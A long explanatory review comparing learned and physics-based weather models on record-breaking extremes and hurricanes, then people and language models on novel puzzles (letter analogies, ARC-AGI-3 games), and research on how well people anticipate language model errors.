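*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested finished models on weather that actually broke records. The records were the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, for each month in each land cell of a fine grid. In 2020 the weather beat these records in 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. The cases are not independent, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells for several days.

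The learned models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and the physics-based model was HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. Over the whole year, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast was made). Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. Results for 2018 followed the same pattern.

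The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES also underestimated large heat and wind records, but much less. The learned models tended to miss the same records, possibly because they share training data.

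Zhang and colleagues concluded that current learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected newer models that forecast a range of outcomes to have the same problem, because those models train on the same historical data.

### What a perfect average forecast does on record days

Two preprints from October 2026 dispute this conclusion, one by Van Velthoven and colleagues and the other by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. Both objections concern the type of forecast. The learned models in the 2020 comparison are deterministic, meaning they give a single value for each place and time. Developers usually train such models to minimise the average squared error, which is lowest when the model predicts the mean of all the possible outcomes. HRES also gives a single value, but it comes from one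 physically possible course of the weather rather than an average over many.

In an invented example, the record is 40°C and, given everything anyone can know today, Friday's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 39°C and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A forecast of 39°C has the lowest expected squared error, 2² = 4, so a perfect forecaster of the mean would never predict a record. Yet a record would occur 31% of the time, and the temperature on those days would average 41.3°C. Forecasting 41.3°C every time would remove the average error on record days but raise the expected squared error over all days to about 9.

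The table shows what happens as we select more extreme Fridays.

| Margin over the record | How often it occurs | Average temperature on those days | Shortfall of the 39°C forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 31% | 41.3°C | 2.3 degrees |
| At least 1 degree | 16% | 42.1°C | 3.1 degrees |
| At least 2 degrees | 7% | 42.9°C | 3.9 degrees |
| At least 3 degrees | 2% | 43.7°C | 4.7 degrees |

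The shortfall grows by about 0.8 degrees for every extra degree of margin. This closely resembles the nearly straight line that Zhang and colleagues found, although this forecaster has made no mistake and has no cap on its forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, whatever the spread of outcomes, the mean must look too low because the selection keeps the hot outcomes and discards the cool ones that the mean also had to cover. Growing underprediction therefore does not by itself show that a model cannot extrapolate.

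But the same arithmetic does not explain why HRES did better. If HRES drew one temperature at random from the bell curve for Friday, it would predict a record 31% of the time, but would be no more likely to do so on days when a record occurred. Its forecasts for those days would still average 39°C, so they would fall short by the same 2.3 degrees on average, and the random draw would add further error. The smaller errors of HRES must come from something else, such as better information about the coming weather or a difference in the scoring.

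Wessel and colleagues found a hint of this in 2022. On heat records, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases. Their explanation is that a single physical run does not shrink towards the mean. But a random draw from the ensemble would be above the mean only about half the time, so either the ensemble was too cool or HRES, with its finer grid, had captured a real effect.

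To address the problem of selecting cases by their outcome, Zhang and colleagues also compared errors in the cases where HRES and a version of GraphCast both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had the smaller errors. Selection by outcome can't explain that result, but the choice of reference data may.

### Which dataset counts as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature everywhere on Earth, so researchers score forecasts against an estimate. Two such estimates are ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, which is the starting state of each HRES forecast. The operational analysis comes from a newer version of the physics-based model and has a finer grid than ERA5. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. This is common practice because it scores each model against the estimate it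 was built around.

Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid, scoring every model against each reference. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of forecasts made two days ahead, for the records that occurred according to ERA5.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against operational analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against operational analysis |
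| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES (physics-based) | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

Each pair of columns uses the same forecasts and selected records, yet the rankings for both heat and cold reverse. The reversal also appears when the researchers select the cases in which a learned model and HRES both forecast a heat record, so the result of the check by Zhang and colleagues depends on the reference too. They used the operational analysis as their reference. Their version of GraphCast had extra training on that analysis, including data from 2020, and HRES still beat it, which is evidence in favour of HRES.

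HRES had smaller errors than the learned models on actual wind records, whichever reference the researchers used. The evidence that the learned models are weak on strong winds is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are weak on heat. However, on the wind records that both had forecast, the learned models did better than HRES when measured against ERA5.

The two reference datasets often differ even on whether a record was broken. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis. Only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

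### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Forecasters who want to warn people about a possible record need to know its probability, which a single predicted value doesn't give. To estimate it, weather services run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting states or in random changes along the way. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability is 30%. Learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, according to Sun and colleagues, so large ensembles take little computing time. Developers train the newest learned models to produce a realistic range of outcomes instead of the mean.

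To judge such forecasts fairly, researchers have to count the days without records too. Otherwise a forecaster could do well by predicting a record every day. The Brier score is the average, over all days, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.7² = 0.49 if a record occurs and 0.3² = 0.09 if it does not.

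Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat records in 2022 from two learned Google ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also included a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, since weather services routinely adjust raw output. They used the operational analysis as the reference for the comparison. The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

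| Ensemble | Records above every member | Records observed for each one forecast | Improvement in Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 | 24% |

The first column counts the worst misses, which are records hotter than every member of the ensemble. Even a perfect ensemble has some. In the Friday example, the real temperature is as likely as any of the 50 members to be the highest of the 51 values, so it exceeds them all about 2% of the time. Nearly all of those days are record days, and record days are 31% of the total, so a perfect ensemble would miss about 6% of records this way. The learned ensembles, which had slightly more members, missed a share not very far from that.

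After a simple correction, the physics-based ensemble matched them on these misses. This was partly because it forecast too many records, so its Brier score improved less. Much of the raw ensemble's error therefore seems to have come from a forecast range that was too narrow and too cool, which a weather service can partly correct without a new model.

The forecasts for London on 19 July 2022 show how misleading such a range can be. Four and a half days ahead, all the ensembles gave similar forecasts. As the day approached, the members of the physics-based ensemble converged on temperatures below the one eventually recorded, and 36 hours ahead all of them were too low. Users normally trust a forecast more when the members agree closely. The learned ensembles still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the recorded value.

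Against ERA5 the result was less clear, because the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore turned to 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles' Brier scores for station records were 7% and 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead, and 16% and 19% better three and a half days ahead. The gap in total misses was smaller, with 50–52% of station records above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Local peaks are hard for any of these systems to predict because a thermometer measures one spot, while a grid value represents a whole area.

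### Further beyond the record

If learned models have a soft cap, they should do worse the further the weather goes beyond the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested this with four learned ensembles on the weather of 2022. They moved the threshold outwards from the record in steps of the local standard deviation of a month's highest value from year to year. If that standard deviation is 1.5°C for a town's hottest July reading and the record is 40°C, a threshold two standard deviations beyond the record is 43°C. Their main score in effect adds up the Brier scores for every temperature above the threshold, so it measures how well a model forecasts both whether the weather will exceed the threshold and by how much.

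In two-day forecasts of heat, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one at the record itself and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. They mostly scored better for cold too, but for most of them the advantage at two days shrank as the cold went further beyond the record. For wind, three of the four learned ensembles scored better at the record, but two of those three scored about 5% worse than the physics-based one in ten-day forecasts at two standard deviations beyond it. The fourth, a small version of Google's GenCast, scored worse for wind throughout.

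The learned ensembles' growing lead on heat is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Only 28 cases in 2022 went two standard deviations beyond a heat record, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwaves. The physics-based ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times too often, so the learned ensembles' lead came mainly from fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases that occurred, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble on a score covering the whole forecast. The evidence on cold is more convincing in this respect, because all four learned ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on the 203 deep cold records that occurred.

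One study found that the physics-based ensemble forecast too few heat records, while the other found that it forecast far too many deep ones. Both studies took their thresholds from ERA5, but Van Velthoven and colleagues also used ERA5 as their main reference. If ECMWF's newer model runs hotter than ERA5 in some places, it will exceed ERA5's records there on days when ERA5 does not. They acknowledge that this mismatch may explain part of the growing lead. When they used the operational analysis instead, the lead on heat still generally grew with depth, but the three systems trained only on ERA5 were mostly behind at the record itself.

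### Better tracks, weak winds

The replies on heat provide little evidence about cyclones, where the controlled experiment found the failure. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength (Categories 1 to 5). In 2025, for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. But learned ensembles do not always forecast tracks better. The researchers mention another benchmark in which an American physics-based ensemble beat the learned ensembles it was compared with.

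Peak winds were too weak in the learned forecasts for the first several days, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Training on ERA5 may be partly responsible, because the winds in its cyclones are also too weak. FGN trained first on ERA5 and then on the operational analysis, but its storms were still similar in strength to ERA5's.

FGN had apparently learned how wind and pressure vary together in hurricanes, even though its winds were too weak and its central pressures too high. Strong winds go with low central pressure, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis. The study included ordinary hurricanes as well as exceptional ones, so it does not show how the models would handle a storm stronger than any in their training data.

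### What the replies leave of the controlled experiment

Training towards the mean does not explain the failure that Sun and colleagues found. Their networks all had the same design and kind of training, and those with strong cyclones in their training data did forecast Category 5 storms. If training towards the mean had caused the failure, those networks would have failed too. Running many forecasts didn't help either, as none of the 255 for each storm, from five networks and 51 starting states, reached the storm's lowest pressure.

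FourCastNet is an older, deterministic model, and a network trained to produce a range of outcomes might do better when strong storms are left out of its training data. Neither reply tested this by retraining such a network. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and they recommend more experiments of this kind.

The findings are compatible if most heat records are new only locally. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a record in one place may resemble conditions elsewhere in the training data, and that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record. Forty degrees in London would then be like a Category 5 storm in one ocean for a network trained on such storms only in other oceans. The evidence from 2022 suggests that learned ensembles can forecast this kind of event about as well as the physics-based ensemble, and often better.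 That evidence doesn't cover storms stronger than any of their kind in the global training data, and the learned model failed in the only controlled test of such a storm so far.

One possible remedy is to simulate such storms with physics-based models and add them to the training data, much as engineers train robots in varied simulations. Sun and colleagues consider this promising, but warn that it is unclear how to place an artificial storm in a realistic global atmosphere. The learned model would also reproduce any errors in the simulated storms.

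### Human forecasters

People still issue official warnings, and they read the output of many models before writing a forecast. Comparing their forecasts with a model's therefore shows what people add to the models, rather than how well they would forecast without them. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) assessed the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts from 2025, the first season in which it used AI models operationally. Every six hours, its forecasters predict a storm's position and strongest wind up to five days ahead.

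Storms are harder to predict in some years than in others, so the centre also reports skill, the improvement over a simple statistical baseline that knows the storm's recent motion and past climate but nothing about the current atmosphere:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Forecasts of Atlantic storms' positions two days ahead were off by an average of 53 nautical miles, or about 100 kilometres. Their skill was 72%, so the baseline's average error must have been about 190 nautical miles (53 / 0.28).

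The average of Google DeepMind's ensemble was the only model more accurate than the forecasters on Atlantic tracks, by a slight margin up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it was more accurate than them from two to five days ahead, even though the forecasters set accuracy records that year.

The forecasters predicted the strength of Atlantic storms better than every model at 12 hours and four days ahead, and about as well as DeepMind's at other lead times. DeepMind's system therefore looks better at predicting intensity than FGN did in the study by Chalumeau and colleagues, but the results are hard to compare. That study took winds from a global grid with points up to 28 kilometres apart, whereas the hurricane centre scores forecasts of a single figure, each storm's strongest sustained wind.

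The season was unusually difficult, with three Category 5 hurricanes in the Atlantic. The forecasters' errors in wind speed two and a half to five days ahead were 40–50% above the average of the previous five years. The baseline's errors rose by up to 90%, so the forecasters' skill relative to that baseline remained near its highest level ever. A major reason for the large errors was the 23 cases of rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots (about 55 kilometres per hour) in a day.

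Forecasters seem to add the most in these cases. They correctly predicted more of the episodes of rapid storm intensification between 2023 and 2025 than the models did. They also scored higher on a measure that divides correct predictions by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. But the centre began using AI models in its operations only in the last of those three seasons, so the comparison is mostly with older models.

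These forecasters have also seen rapid intensification many times. The FourCastNet experiment has no human counterpart, because nobody can remove a forecaster's memory of every strong hurricane. The forecasters' record shows that experienced people with good models can improve on most of those models when a storm changes quickly, but not whether they would foresee a storm stronger than any they had known, especially if all their models underestimated its strength.

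## Puzzles and games nobody has seen before: people and language models

Forecasters remember past hurricanes, but researchers can invent puzzles that no person or model has seen before. In two recent tests that did this, people started well ahead of language models. The best model took about six months to catch up on one of them. The results of both tests depend on how much the people and the models already knew.

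### From letters to symbols

If *ab* changes to *ac*, what should *gh* change to? Most people answer *gi*, because the last letter moved one place along the alphabet. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave puzzles like this to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. There were five puzzles in ordinary letters, five in Greek letters and five in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. Solvers could see each alphabet in order. The invented one began:

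`* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`

The first puzzle then becomes "If `* @` changes to `* %`, what should `~ $` change to?" The answer is `~ {`, because `{` comes after `$` in the list. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Solver | Ordinary letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
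| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The University of Amsterdam announced the result as 67% for children and 34% for AI. The 34% is the four models' average on the symbols alone. The models averaged 73% on ordinary letters, which is better than the children. The children did no worse when the alphabet changed, while every model got worse with each step away from ordinary letters.

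Difficulty following the new order does not fully explain the models' trouble with analogies. When Stevenson and colleagues asked which symbol came before or after a given one, Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its performance on analogies still fell. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) had likewise found that GPT models could usually name the next or previous letter in a made-up alphabet.

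Some of the answers marked wrong are defensible, though. If *ab* changes to *ac*, one possible rule is the literal "replace the last letter with *c*", which turns *gh* into *gc*. People never answered this way, but the models did in 5–21% of cases. Counting these answers as correct would raise GPT-4o's score over all three alphabets from 65% to 78% and Llama's from 60% to 68%, compared with 66% for the children. Llama's decline would remain, because even if all its literal answers were on the symbol puzzles, counting them would raise its score there only from 27% to about 51%.

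The announcement, from shortly before the paper's journal publication in January 2026, described the four as among "today's leading AI models", but all of them date from 2024. They also had to answer within 10 tokens (short pieces of text), too few to work through the list. Stevenson and colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-4 solved such puzzles by writing and running a program that numbered the symbols. Larger models also did markedly better on the symbols than smaller ones. Newer models reason at length before they answer and may well do better, so the 34% is not a guide to what a 2026 model would score.

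### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a harder test, does have results for current models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI systems learn new tasks, released it in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 small video games, 25 of them public.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. People see the grid on a screen, while models receive it as text. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, and models are told little more than that they are playing a game and should win. In one game, for example, players have to discover that they are in a maze with guards and moving patrols. The grid changes only after an action, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is easy and shows how the game works, and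 later levels require players to combine what they have learned.

To measure human play, the foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where ten people tried each candidate game. It kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule. Many games had six or more successful players, but the claim doesn't mean that a typical person can finish all of them.

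The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the baseline (or the slower of the middle two). The model's score for that level is:

level score = (baseline actions / model's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 actions scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. A model that matches the baseline on the first two levels, needs twice as many actions on the third and then gets stuck scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%.

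A player who matches the baseline on every level scores 100%, but the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a lower human figure, but the scoring method makes it clear that the average tester scored well below 100%.

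### One model, two scores

At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that completed only the first of five levels in every game, at the human baseline, would have scored 6.7%, so even the best model made almost no progress. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These scores are for games the foundation keeps private. The models played them through its standard harness, the software that passes the grid to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

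ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, where it scored 99.9%. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only what it wrote in its replies. According to OpenAI's July article, the oldest moves also drop out once the record gets too long. The second harness preserves the private reasoning and condenses long histories into summaries. OpenAI had found that these two settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

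Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness, compared with 35.2% on the standard one. Setting reasoning to low gave a lower score on the standard harness, 17.5%. This may be because a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its replies, which the standard harness keeps.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%. TNW also quotes two Stanford researchers who object to companies rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Here the choice of harness mattered, but picking the best run hardly did, since all six reasoning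 settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on the second harness.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it is the same for every developer's model, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage with such a simple interface. The 62.7% figure is therefore better for comparing models. The 99.9% figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next. The second harness also contains no advice about the games and uses general features that OpenAI makes available to any developer.

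On that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation reports that leading models, once they have worked out the rules, tend to play about as efficiently as people. It had expected that a model might solve a game but still need far more exploration than a person.

TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness Nvidia built. The result means much less if those levels came from the public games. The software company Agno lists runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 public levels, but it did so after reading notes from its earlier attempts, so the games were no longer new to it.

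### Can a new kind of game stay new?

Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but not from practising on similar ones. A developer could generate thousands of games in the same format and train the model on those, much as engineers train a robot hand on simulated variations. Each secret game would then be another variation on games the model had already practised.

The foundation believes that something like this happened to its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. When it gave such puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. But in its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Its training data evidently included ARC puzzles, though this doesn't show how much of its score came from that.

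For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the private games deliberately different from the public ones, as well as harder. It also required games to differ from each other, and considered two games too similar if a single program that could play both was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

Some evidence suggests that preparation for particular games doesn't carry over to others. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize (2026), reporting on a later contest, mentions an entrant who found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict the official score.

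Astra's high score on the private games is therefore good evidence that it didn't merely learn the public ones. It's weaker evidence that Astra hadn't practiced on ARC-like games in general, because the private games share the public games' grid, few actions and level structure. There is also a small risk that the private games leak, since the foundation has to send them through a developer's system to test its model.

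Results on other tests could help to distinguish broad ability from preparation. TNW reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor on the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in use at launch, and did worse on some tasks, such as banking support and scientific programming. We would expect this if Astra's gain were specific to puzzle games. But these tasks resemble work that models have long trained on, so they are weak evidence of how a model handles something new.

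More convincing evidence would come from games in another format, written after the model's training ended, or from a large gain on an unrelated test of unfamiliar problems, such as the exam of 85 visual problems on which people did far better than GPT-5.5. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

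### People without their usual clues

The human players in San Francisco had not seen the games before either, but they could draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people mostly learn as infants. The foundation designed the games around this knowledge. Players may need to know that objects persist and collide, that things fall or bounce, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, and that some objects pursue goals. The games use no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, so they do not rely on what people learn from culture.

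In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much that early knowledge matters by preventing players from using it. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then changed how the game looked or responded without changing its underlying structure. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

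| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders must be climbed in a zigzag | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background hides what one can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Hidden surfaces, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere | 7.7 | 20.2 |
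| All of these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys slowed people down less, and they took about 3 minutes either way. Knowing what a key or a ladder looks like helped, but people relied even more on the general assumptions that a distinct object is worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike. People took about 11 times as long when all the visual clues were hidden, and they wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many of those who finished said they could do so only by memorising the game.

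For comparison, Dubey and colleagues trained a learning program from scratch on versions of a smaller game. It needed about 4 million actions, and disguising the objects or surfaces made no significant difference because it had no prior knowledge of them. It needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, whose design in effect assumes that similar things look alike.

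People needed about 3,000 actions for the original version of this smaller game and 6,500 for a disguised version. Even without many of their usual clues, people were still about 600 times as efficient as the program. Some of that advantage must have come from knowledge the disguise left intact, such as how gravity and arrow keys work. The program dates from 2018. Current language models differ from it because they, like people, bring a great deal of knowledge to a new game.

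Prior knowledge can also mislead. Another game showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space. The 30 people who played assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A preference for simple rules

People generalise badly in other tasks too, and often in the same way. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) review the evidence in *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization and Distinguish It From Generalization in Machines?* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*) and argue that people prefer simple rules even when a simple rule is wrong.

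In one experiment, people and rats learned to sort images into two categories. A single feature determined the category in one version of the task, while the other version required combining two features. People and rats learned both versions equally well, but when new images appeared, people's performance on the second version dropped substantially and the rats' did not. The people had apparently looked for a rule, while the rats had gone by overall similarity to the images they knew.

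People also tend to replace curves with straight lines. Suppose that doses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of a poison cause symptoms with severities of 1, 4, 9 and 16. If the pattern of squares continues, a dose of 10 will cause a severity of 100, but someone who extends the last step in a straight line will predict 58. Like the learned rule for the container, the straight line may be accurate near the known cases and very inaccurate further away.

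Practice at one task may not improve performance even on a task that looks almost the same. Thalmann and Schulz cite studies in which people improved greatly at one working-memory exercise without getting better at very similar ones. They suggest that a skill transfers only when the new task lets people use the same mental representations, as when a flautist who can read music takes up the piano. People also find it hard to stop relying on a feature that used to matter when a different one becomes relevant.

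An observer who knows that people favour straight lines and single features can often foresee these failures. Thalmann and Schulz conclude that people do well on a new task when it follows a simple rule about something noticeable, because a lifetime of experience helps them find that rule quickly. Otherwise, they may need thousands of examples with feedback.

The letter puzzles meet this condition. The children had not seen the symbols used as an alphabet, but they already knew what an alphabet is, and "take the next one" is a simple rule. The ARC games meet it partly by design, because the foundation returned a game to its developer for changes if fewer than two of ten people could finish it. Good human scores on both tests therefore show that people can quickly apply familiar ideas to new material with very few examples, but not that they would cope if those ideas stopped working.

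Dubey and colleagues made a version of their game with all the visual clues hidden, gravity reversed and the keys randomly reassigned, then played it themselves. They found it extremely hard to finish, even though they had designed the game and had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

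## Foreseeing where a language model will fail

Anyone who gives a task to a language model has to judge beforehand whether the model will get it right. Boeing made a similar judgement about pilots and was wrong. People's sense of which pictures are hard only partly predicts which ones an image network will get wrong, because people and networks often fail on different pictures. Researchers have measured how well people predict language models' failures, and have developed statistical forecasts and rehearsals that might do better.

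### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Each person then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. Someone who sees a model get a chemistry question wrong, for example, may trust it less with a question about metabolism. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks, including law, literature and reasoning puzzles.

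For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples. BERT scored 0.81 on this prediction task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people revise their expectations in fairly regular ways.

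Those expectations can still be wrong, and the consequences can be worse with a better model. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three kinds of question. If there are ten of each, the user gives the first model only the 10 arithmetic questions and gets 10 right answers, but gives the second model all 30 and gets 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The second model is at least as good on every question, but it is the worse choice when mistakes are serious.

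To measure this effect, Vafa and colleagues scored each pair of questions as follows:

score = *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, *b* is the probability of success that a person would expect, and *α* is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. Using the model is worthwhile on average if *b* is greater than *α*(1 − *b*), that is, if *b* is greater than *α*/(1 + *α*). An *α* of 1 therefore suits a user who needs a 50% chance of success, and an *α* of 99 suits one who needs 99%. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them so that the maximum was 1.

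Of eight models, GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, had the highest score at the 99% threshold (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are serious, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

The evidence for a reversal is weaker than this sounds. With an *α* of 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. The two scores mean that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of success on the questions it got wrong, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. These expectations are also BERT's predictions of what people would believe after seeing one answer, and nobody in the study chose which questions to give a model. The study does suggest that GPT-4's errors were no easier for people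 to foresee than a weak model's.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Some participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complex ones. Participants then made real choices by bidding for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

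The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. This 6-cent drop was small compared with the 20-cent drop in the tool's apparent value, from 45 cents (a 90% chance of winning 50 cents) to 25 (a 50% chance). However, participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have expected less success than they had seen in the demonstration. The researchers had predicted that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids more, but bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a difference that chance could explain.

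Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a tool with unusual weaknesses as long as they can learn what those weaknesses are. A calculator is better than any person at arithmetic and useless at conversation, and people readily rely on it because they know this. Learning the weaknesses of an AI system seems harder. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

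### Errors on easy questions

A cautious user might trust a model with easy questions and check its answers to hard ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether this works in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They evaluated 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming cities near other cities, answering science questions and transforming text, for instance by rearranging a timetable. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how likely people thought an average person was to fail.

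Models made more errors on questions that people considered harder, so people's sense of difficulty is a useful guide on average. But users could count on a right answer at almost no level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and no model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 came closest to being reliable on the science questions, where it was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty.

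The researchers also separated wrong answers from avoidant ones, in which a model declined to answer, hedged or produced text that was not an answer. The newer models, which developers had made larger and trained further to follow instructions, gave more right answers, but they also gave wrong answers in many cases where older models had given avoidant ones.

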